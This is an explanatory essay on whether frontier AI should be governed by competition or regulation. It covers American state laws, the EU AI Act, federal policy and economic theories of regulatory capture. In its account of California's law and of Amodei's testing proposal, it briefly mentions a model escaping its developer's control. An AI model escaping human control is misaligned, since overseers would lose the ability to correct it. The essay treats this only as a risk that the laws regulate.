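# Competition or regulation for frontier AI, and the problem of regulatory capture

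## The dispute and the rules in force

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Politicians, companies and scholars disagree over who should decide how fast and how carefully new models are built. Some would leave the decision to competing developers and their customers, while others would give a government part of it. Unusually, several of the leading companies are themselves asking for binding rules. Many opponents of such rules are suspicious of the request, because a rule that only large companies can afford to follow may shield them from smaller rivals.

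Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered, in its making or its enforcement, toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. In this dispute, the accusation of capture rests on the difference between an incumbent, a company already established in the market, and an entrant, a new competitor. A barrier to entry is a cost or legal requirement that entrants must overcome and that weighs less on incumbents. People who fear such barriers tend to favour open-market development, which leaves the pace and form of AI to developers and customers under general law, without AI-specific rules or approvals. They often worry in particular about how barriers would affect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot supervise or recall copies that strangers hold.

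Supporters of regulation start from external costs, which are harms to people other than the buyer and seller. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the model's price does not include the patients' losses.

### The range of instruments

Government policies can range from light to heavy intervention, and they are easiest to compare by how much they require before a model is released to the public.

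General law imposes no requirements in advance. People harmed by a product can sue, and prosecutors can charge someone who uses AI to commit fraud. Legislatures can make the law more explicit by writing a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable precautions, into statute. Although liability comes after the event, damages for a catastrophe could exceed any fine in the AI laws now in force.

A transparency rule requires developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, but not to get approval. Mandatory outside checking goes further and takes two forms, which people often confuse. An auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, while a tester examines the model itself for dangerous abilities. A company with a dangerous model could pass an audit if its promises were weak.

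A stronger rule lets the government block a release, but only if it finds the model unsafe. Licensing forbids building or releasing a model without prior government approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed this to the US Senate in 2023 for the most capable systems.

Lawmakers have to decide whom any AI rule covers. Many use a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and the usual American threshold is 10^26 FLOP. This threshold may or may not keep matching the frontier as training methods change.

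Two other legal devices matter to the dispute but do not fit on this scale. Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, and it can make the rules looser or stricter depending on what replaces the state laws. An antitrust exemption allows competitors to make agreements that competition law would or might otherwise forbid, such as an agreement to slow down together.

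### Who holds which position

David Sacks, President Trump's most prominent adviser on AI, says developers are responsible for making their technology safe. In a September 2026 interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the warnings about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that existing law already makes most harmful uses of AI a crime, and that large AI companies should be free to build fast but not to form a government-protected cartel. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended "permissionless innovation", in which inventors need no prior approval and the law deals with problems as they appear.

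Anthropic favors strict regulation. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also wanted the government to have the legal power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that Anthropic would be accused of trying to lock in its own dominance. By September Altman and Elon Musk of xAI were also calling for more government oversight, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

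Some people want regulation but distrust the companies that ask for it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for denying that AI needs rules, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Others want the government to impose obligations and private bodies to supervise compliance. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must buy oversight from one of them.

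| Position | Named holders | Preferred point on the range |
|---|---|---|
| Market advocates | David Sacks, Marc Andreessen, Adam Thierer | General law, applied after harm occurs |
| Companies asking for binding rules | Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Sam Altman) | Anthropic: mandatory testing and a power to block releases. OpenAI: more government oversight, and in 2023 licensing |
| Critics of corporate power | Timothy Noah | Binding rules that the leading companies do not write |
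| Supporters of private oversight | Gillian Hadfield, Jack Clark | Mandatory outside supervision by competing private bodies |

Most of the disagreement is about how much to regulate and who will end up controlling the regulation, rather than whether to regulate at all. Andreessen relies on criminal law, which is a kind of regulation, and Amodei's proposal would let developers train models without a licence.

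### The state laws

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and all three laws require transparency or slightly more. California passed the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

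The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act targets catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

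Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A large developer must also publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and guards its model weights (the trained parameters). It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state its summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The act also protects employees who report dangers.

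California lets each company set its own standard for how safe a model must be. The state penalises a large developer for breaking its published promises, for failing to publish or report, and for making materially false statements. The developer may change its promises as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the companies at the frontier. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has reporting duties but does not face this fine.

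California's legislators evidently had smaller firms in mind. Their findings include the aim of not burdening companies behind the frontier. The act also provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same 10^26 threshold as California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes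 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and the same $500 million revenue line for large developers. Developers must file disclosures, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents, and the law firm Davis Polk noted that the most significant duties fall on the large ones. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, or $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

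New York kept a provision that California lacks, which lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explained. The office could tighten the duties without a new statute, but it also gives companies a second place to lobby after the legislature has finished.

Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The act repeats California's definitions and thresholds almost word for word and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, this is the first such requirement in a state AI law. The duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit both begin on January 1, 2028. The auditor and the developer may hold no financial interest in each other, and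 payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the public report is redacted. The auditor checks compliance with the act and with the company's own framework, so this is an audit in the sense above and not a test of whether the model is dangerous. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) described the change as a move from self-reported compliance to verification.

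Illinois also shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not build, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement each year and paying its share of the cost of administering the act. The statement covers such matters as the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act gives the state agency no safety test to apply before accepting it, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

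Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the three laws essentially a national framework because they reach the same companies through the same thresholds. That is a fair description of their coverage, but the framework is for disclosure, and none of the laws requires a developer to get a state's approval of a model's safety before releasing it.

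### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has stricter requirements and penalties. It applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of open-weight models released under a free licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the models pose "systemic risk". The act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

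These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is $300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This puts Europe in the same part of the range as Amodei's proposal, although the power applies after release and the act requires no licence.

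### The federal order and the preemption fight

Congress has passed no comparable statute. The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to measure the cyber abilities of AI models through a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days, with no penalty if they decline. The order also states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

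Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before a company shares the model with other "trusted partners", a smaller group than the public. Press accounts described them as a period before release. Even so, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described a sharp turn in policy. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. In September, technology executives signed a separate accord as Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

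The administration has been less hesitant about state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those they judge to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override one.

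Two drafts in Congress would replace state duties with federal ones. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a proposal to bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In exchange, leading developers would undergo audits twice a year, more often than in Illinois. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version that would impose a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe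 models, and it would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Neither draft has become law. Trump dismissed the September calls for limits on AI as a "conspiracy", and Republican Senator Rick Scott asked the Associated Press why anyone would expect AI legislation from a Congress that had not passed a budget. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker blamed industry influence when he signed the Illinois act, saying that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". His accusation differs from the usual charge of regulatory capture, which is that the leading companies want rules in order to keep rivals out.

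## How regulation can come to serve the regulated companies

The idea that companies may want to be regulated comes mainly from economists at the University of Chicago. According to *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), economists for most of the twentieth century followed Cecil Pigou in treating regulation as the work of a benevolent planner who corrects market failures. George Stigler came to doubt this after he and Claire Friedland studied the regulation of electric utilities and found no evidence that it had lowered prices for consumers. He wanted to know why regulation existed and lasted if it failed at its stated purpose.

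### Why an industry might want rules

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He described a market in which politicians supply regulation and industries give them votes, campaign money and other help in return. Stigler listed four ways an industry can use the government's power to coerce people, which companies lack: obtaining a subsidy, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products (as butter producers wanted to do with margarine) and having the state enforce fixed prices.

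Stigler thought control over entry was usually worth more to an industry than cash. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. By his figures, the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive, but existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and pointed out that the federal airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

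Rules can restrict competition even when they have an obvious public purpose. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. The limits protected the roads, but they also protected the railroads from a new competitor. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average railroad haul was longer, since trucks threatened long-haul traffic less. For four-wheel trucks, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits among states. The findings about roads and railroads suggest that the same limits served both a public purpose and a private one.

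Stigler's other test was weaker. He expected larger and more urban occupations to obtain licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he acknowledged that the results were not robust. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses of Stigler's article. The first is its tendency to overclaim, and the essay's main example is the "as a rule" sentence. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture". Later writers attached the phrase to his argument.

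Voters often fail to stop an industry from doing this. Stigler's explanation draws on the economist Mancur Olson, whose book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small stakes. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $10 each and gives four companies $200 million each. The customers lose $1 billion and the companies gain only $800 million. But studying the rule to save $10 isn't worth a customer's time, and a customer who campaigned against it would bear the whole cost while everyone else shared the benefit, while each company can easily afford lobbyists.

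Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, modified the theory in 1976. In his model, regulators seek political support from several groups. They favour one group only until a further favour would lose them as much support elsewhere as it gained. An industry therefore gets some of what it wants, but rarely all of it. Every group also contains winners and losers, according to the account of his work in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*.

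Peltzman later pointed out a larger problem with Stigler's account, in an essay included in Lancieri and colleagues' collection. Industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, as they did with the consumer reforms of the Progressive Era, the labour reforms of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. Once a regulator exists, however, the industry usually has a prominent part in what it does. If Peltzman is right, Stigler's theory is a better guide to what a body such as New York's new AI office does later than to why a legislature creates one.

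Stigler noticed that small companies have more influence in politics than their market share would suggest. Under the original oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest could import only 3.8%. The American AI laws use revenue thresholds to exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties, which fits this pattern better than the idea that the rules were written for the largest company.

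### Bootleggers, Baptists and ignorant regulators

Companies rarely cite profit when they ask for a rule, and they are more likely to get it if other people want the same rule for better reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle joined the US Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, expecting to teach regulators how to avoid needless costs. To his surprise, some industry representatives feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this using laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal liquor while the bars are closed. Regulators are also content, because the laws are easy to administer.

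Yandle thought such alliances work best when there is a serious public concern to address, as there was with alcohol. His theory doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol. He also thought the resulting rules are hard to remove, because they come from a hard-won political bargain and the winners will defend them.

A regulator's lack of information gives companies another source of influence. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a legislature that relies on an agency to find out a company's true costs. A company with low costs profits if the legislature believes they are high, so it has a reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet, for instance with the prospect of a job. The legislature can respond by paying the agency to report honestly, or by writing rules under which less money depends on the report. Influence over the agency is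 worth more when the company knows much more than the legislature. An AI developer might know much more about the cost of a safety test, or about what its newest model can do.

None of this requires bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cites Laffont and Tirole in its case against a central AI regulator, makes the same point about capture in general. An official who hears mostly from companies may sincerely come to see the problem as they do.

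### How a costly rule can pay

A company can benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule raises its rivals' costs enough. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why. A dominant company that tries to ruin its competitors by cutting prices loses money at first and may never get it back. If it can raise their costs instead, they sell less immediately, and it can charge more or gain market share without waiting for anyone to go bankrupt. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant company.

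Their model has one dominant company, which sets the price, and many small rivals, which follow it. The dominant company profits if, at its existing level of output, the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its own average cost. For small changes, this happens when:

own cost increase ÷ rivals' cost increase < 1 ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s))

Here *m* is the dominant company's market share, *d* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and *s* is the percentage by which the rivals expand their output in response to the same rise. The dominant company's cost increase is measured in average cost, and the rivals' in the cost of producing one more unit. If *d* is 1, *s* is 2 and the dominant company has half the market, the right-hand side is one half, so the rule must raise the rivals' costs by more than twice as much as the dominant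 company's. If it has 90% of the market, the rule must raise them by more than six times as much, because a company that already has nearly all the customers has little to gain by hurting its few remaining rivals.

This model is about costs that grow with output. Early research concentrated on such costs, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. But many of the costs of an AI safety law are fixed. A developer writes one safety framework whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. A fixed cost does not make it more expensive for a rival to serve another customer, so its main effect on competition is to keep some companies out of the market.

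Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. An incumbent with $20 billion in yearly revenue would pay 0.025% of it, while an entrant with $10 million would pay 50%.

Investors care about what the entrant will eventually earn, so these percentages alone don't determine whether it stays out. If investors discount future money at 10% a year, paying $5 million every year forever is equivalent to paying $50 million now. The rule therefore deters an entrant whose business would otherwise be worth less than $50 million. A venture that investors value at $2 billion will still go ahead, but will be slightly less profitable. Fixed costs of this size are a serious obstacle to modest ventures, but a minor one to a company raising billions to train a frontier model.

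The incumbent gains on balance when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the amount by which the rule reduces the probability of entry, *L* is the yearly profit the incumbent would lose to an entrant, and *C* is the incumbent's compliance cost. If the incumbent keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, a rule that is certain to keep out one entrant with $10 million in revenue saves it $2.5 million when all of the entrant's customers would have come from the incumbent, and less otherwise. To outweigh the incumbent's $5 million compliance cost, the rule would have to keep out more than two such entrants, or one whose revenue would have grown beyond $20 million.

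But entrants also push prices down. If an entrant forced the incumbent to cut its prices by just 0.1% while selling the same amount, the incumbent would lose $20 million a year. The rule then pays for itself if it reduces the probability of entry by more than 25 percentage points. So the incumbent has much more reason to fear a small company that might start a price war than one that will stay small.

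Suppose now that the legislature exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0 |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

The small entrant now pays nothing unless it grows large enough to afford compliance. The incumbent still pays $5 million but loses most of the protection. But the exemption creates a problem for companies near the threshold. At the same profit margin, a company with $499 million in revenue would have to grow past $519 million before the extra profit covered the cost of complying. It might put off expanding, or sell itself to a larger company that already complies.

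### The theory applied to AI

Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in his 2023 essay. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. His bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competition. He suspected that people who earn a living by warning about AI were bootleggers too. He expected the bootleggers to win. He cited as a precedent the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, and argued that the biggest banks had grown bigger since.

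Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's view that Dodd-Frank's administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. He compares the law to the requirement that drug companies prove new medicines safe and effective, which also favours large companies. But he claims that such rules may do good overall and still reduce competition. This conclusion is more moderate than Andreessen's, and the Dodd-Frank example supports it at least as well.

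The R Street Institute, where Thierer works, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Thierer puts more weight on who drafts the rules, and another R Street article cites his observation that AI incumbents often write regulation themselves. The article argues that lawmakers respond to public anxiety without expertise of their own, and so turn to the companies they intend to regulate.

The most detailed treatment of the subject is *AI safety and regulatory capture*, by the philosopher Thomas Metcalf (2025). Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, describes the injustices that captured rules could create, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. His stated aim is to urge caution. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) takes from Metcalf three features that make an industry vulnerable to capture: rapid innovation, companies that know more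 than their regulators, and concentrated resources.

Dickinson explains how these features could work together. Federal agencies are severely short of staff with AI expertise, partly because they cannot match private salaries. Even an expert official will not know how a company adjusts its models after release or how it weighs one risk against another. The official has to ask the company, which can describe its own internal procedures as "best practices", knowing that competitors with less money or a different design will struggle to follow them. Since the technology changes quickly, the official soon has to ask again. A few rich companies can also organise far more easily than the public can, as Olson's theory predicts.

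All of this is plausible, but the same features can also work against capture. Yandle thought technological change was one of the main reasons protective rules break down, since companies can get trapped by rules that suit an obsolete technology. He believed this had helped end AT&T's telephone monopoly. Even a small number of companies can have opposing interests. A developer that releases open-weight models would lose from restrictions that a developer of closed models could easily accept, so the two may lobby against each other.

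Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a privacy ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer. Industry groups lobbied for favourable definitions and exceptions rather than trying to kill the bill. In its own assessment of the later regulations, California expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Yet Dickinson accepts that the act meaningfully expanded users' rights, and that the result could have come about without anyone acting in bad faith.

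### When the company and the public both gain

Capture theory explains why a company might want a rule, but it does not show that the rule is bad. Manufacturers of fire doors profit when a building code requires fire doors, and the code may still save lives. Judging a rule requires comparing the harm it prevents with the burdens it imposes, including any loss of competition. In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, a measure that raises costs and prices without increasing demand leaves society worse off, but if it also makes customers value the product more, the gains may outweigh the losses.

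*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) analyses two hypothetical companies, one that builds a general AI model and one that adapts it for a particular use. Both decide how much to invest in safety and performance. Some rules made the product safer and left both companies better off. But a badly designed minimum standard reduced overall safety, because the first company relied on the work that the law demanded from the second. These are mathematical results, not observations of real companies, but they show that a rule that benefits the companies need not harm the public. They also give supporters of regulation a reason to worry about badly designed rules even without regulatory capture.

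Motives are a poor guide for a similar reason. A chief executive can believe that AI is dangerous and also notice that a safety law would help the company, and outsiders cannot easily tell which matters more to the executive.

It is easier to look at what a company asks for. In the example above, an exemption for small companies removes most of the incumbent's gain from keeping them out, so an incumbent that mainly wanted protection from small entrants should oppose it. If the incumbent supports the exemption, that is weak evidence against the simplest version of the capture charge, because the company may be more worried about mid-sized rivals or may have accepted the exemption to get the bill passed. It also helps to look at whether a rule would require the company to change anything. A law that turns its existing practices into a legal minimum places almost no burden on it, while a law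 that lets the government block its next model could do it serious harm.

### Capture that weakens rules

Companies can use their influence to obtain too little regulation, as well as too much or the wrong kind. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and David Moss of Harvard Business School have tried to define regulatory capture precisely enough to cover all these cases. Their definition requires deciding what the public interest is, which is difficult. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers can identify it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This gives them something to measure, but it will miss cases in which the industry shaped the statute itself.

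Capture is also a matter of degree. Moss and Carpenter call it strong when the regulation does more harm than good, and weak when the regulation is worse than it could have been but still better than nothing. They think most regulation, and perhaps all of it, is weakly captured, and they suspect that strong capture is far less common. Repealing a rule makes sense when capture is strong, but would leave the public worse off when capture is weak. Dickinson's privacy example looks like weak capture, if the new rights were worth more than the costs.

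Carpenter and Moss (2013), who edited the Tobin Project's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the term "corrosive capture" for influence that makes regulation weaker than the public interest requires. An industry can soften a bill, persuade an agency not to enforce a law, or prevent a rule from being issued. In these cases the industry wants the state to do less, unlike Stigler's refiners and airlines, which wanted it to act. In one chapter, Carpenter examines whether corrosive capture has happened in American drug regulation.

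In a study published in 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI unregulated or weakly regulated, and less that it would produce rules protecting established companies. These interviews can't establish how often such capture happens.

The same suspicion should apply to companies that oppose regulation. Stigler began his article by calling the state "a potential resource or threat to every industry", and companies have as much reason to fight the threat as to seek the resource. Someone who discounts Anthropic's request for mandatory testing because Anthropic might profit from it should also discount the objections of a company that would have to pay for the tests. The same goes for investors such as Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has money in AI companies that new rules could burden. Even the accusation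 of capture can be a lobbying tactic, since it lets a large company present its opposition to regulation as a defence of small companies. Companies can also change sides. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months later was lobbying against what the institute called a minor safety provision.

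Market advocates reasonably reply that critics often compare the free market with an ideal law, but legislatures do not pass ideal laws. Dickinson says that the real choice is "between the status quo and whatever Google might wish the law to be". Also, when a company defeats a rule, its rivals can still compete with it, whereas a protective rule puts the power of the state on the company's side. And if Yandle is right that such rules are hard to remove, waiting is safer, because a legislature can add a missing rule later.

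The reply is strongest against licensing, where the law itself can close the market to new companies, and less convincing about lighter rules. Dickinson's own example, the California privacy act, does not fit the choice he describes, because it was neither the status quo nor the law Google would have written.

Waiting is also harder to reverse than the reply suggests. In 1971 Peltzman worked on a plan to deregulate American trucking and railroads. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the railroads and shippers who stood to gain did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, had the plan killed. He revived it as president in 1975, after inflation and the cost of bankrupt railroads had made the existing system too expensive to keep. Peltzman concluded that the status quo is very hard to change politically until it stops being viable.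 The same can be true when the status quo is an absence of regulation. If legislators add AI rules only when doing without them has become intolerable, the kind of catastrophe the rules were supposed to prevent may have to happen first.

Companies that oppose AI rules sometimes also seek the government's help rather than accept being left to general law. They may ask Congress to override state laws without replacing them, or to protect the companies from lawsuits.

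## The case for governing AI by competition, and where markets fail

Advocates of open-market development are suspicious of regulators, and they also argue that competition handles a new technology better than any authority could, even an honest and well-staffed one. They give several reasons, some of which apply better to ordinary software than to frontier AI.

### Knowledge, experiment and delay

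In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the main economic problem is how to use knowledge that no single person has. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week. A central board cannot collect such facts in time, and it loses most of them when it turns them into statistics. Prices solve much of the problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce.

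The same reasoning applies to many decisions about AI. The people who run a machine shop know which tasks they would trust to a model and which mistakes they would catch, while an official deciding whether to allow the model's release does not. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, relies on a similar mechanism in the company's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026). He plans to auction computing capacity so that it goes to the uses people value most.

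But Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though he added that someone would still have to choose them. Whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus is a scientific question, and a machine shop's local knowledge does not help answer it. Neither does the model's price, because the virus's victims take no part in the sale. A follower of Hayek could reply that the law should make developers pay for such harm and let them work out how to avoid it. That would keep decisions dispersed, but it would work only if developers could afford the damages.

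Hayek's argument also requires real competition. He called monopoly a halfway house between competition and central planning, one that few people like when they see it. If a handful of companies make all the frontier models, they already do much of the planning centrally.

Thierer defends permissionless innovation on the grounds that people discover what is dangerous mainly by trying things. He applied this argument to AI in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). If developers must prove a product safe before they may sell it, he argued, they lose the chance to learn from mistakes and improve the design. Rules written in advance can also miss dangers nobody foresaw, and they become outdated. He cited a Deloitte survey which found that 68% of federal regulations had never been updated. He would rather rely on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection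 law. AEI, a free-market think tank, used a similar argument against a White House plan to vet models. It conceded that standards developed by practitioners would emerge more slowly and messily than a licensing regime, but thought they would keep adapting.

Trial and error works only if people can recover from the error. Thierer accepts this and would allow the strictest precautions for harms that are, for instance, irreversible or catastrophic, with autonomous weapons among his examples. Writing before ChatGPT's release, he thought the vast majority of AI was nothing like a weapon, which is still true. But his principle does not settle whether the few most capable models belong in the exception. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, comes closer to including them. He would keep permissionless innovation for what he calls "Boring AI" and reserve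 intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier".

But proof can arrive too late. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that some epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 because it was less prevalent than flu. With exponential growth, a problem can look small until shortly before it is unmanageable. Thierer replies that critics should have to weigh costs against benefits using proper risk analysis, rather than just describe something frightening. That demand is fair, but the best evidence about a new model is usually held by the company that made it, so a law requiring companies to report incidents would help people learn by trial and error.

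Delay can also kill people, as when a patient dies a year before a cure arrives. That death is as serious as one caused by an accident, but nobody can sue over a drug that does not exist yet. Amodei feels strongly about this. In a post on X, translated into Chinese in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), he recalled that his father died of hepatitis C a few years before a drug arrived that cures 95% of patients. He has called for faster drug approval so that regulators do not hold up medicines discovered with AI.

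Zuckerberg makes a version of this argument about the race with China. He says rivals copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable. He argues that a policy that delayed American releases by one month could let foreign models pull ahead.

How much society loses from a delay depends on what customers can use in the meantime. If a rival already sells a similar model, customers lose little by waiting a month for a slightly better one, but the developer can still lose a great deal. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer quoted by Willison (2026), explains that a model earns most of its money in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. So a developer's estimate of the losses from a delay may be a poor guide to what everyone else would lose. Ball would reply that investors are paying for enormous data centres because they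 expect these profits, and will build fewer if governments keep restricting sales. This is a better argument against long or unpredictable delays than against a fixed period of testing. Zuckerberg also makes an exception, writing that when American companies are more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with new risks may be the safer choice.

### Spreading power and building resilience

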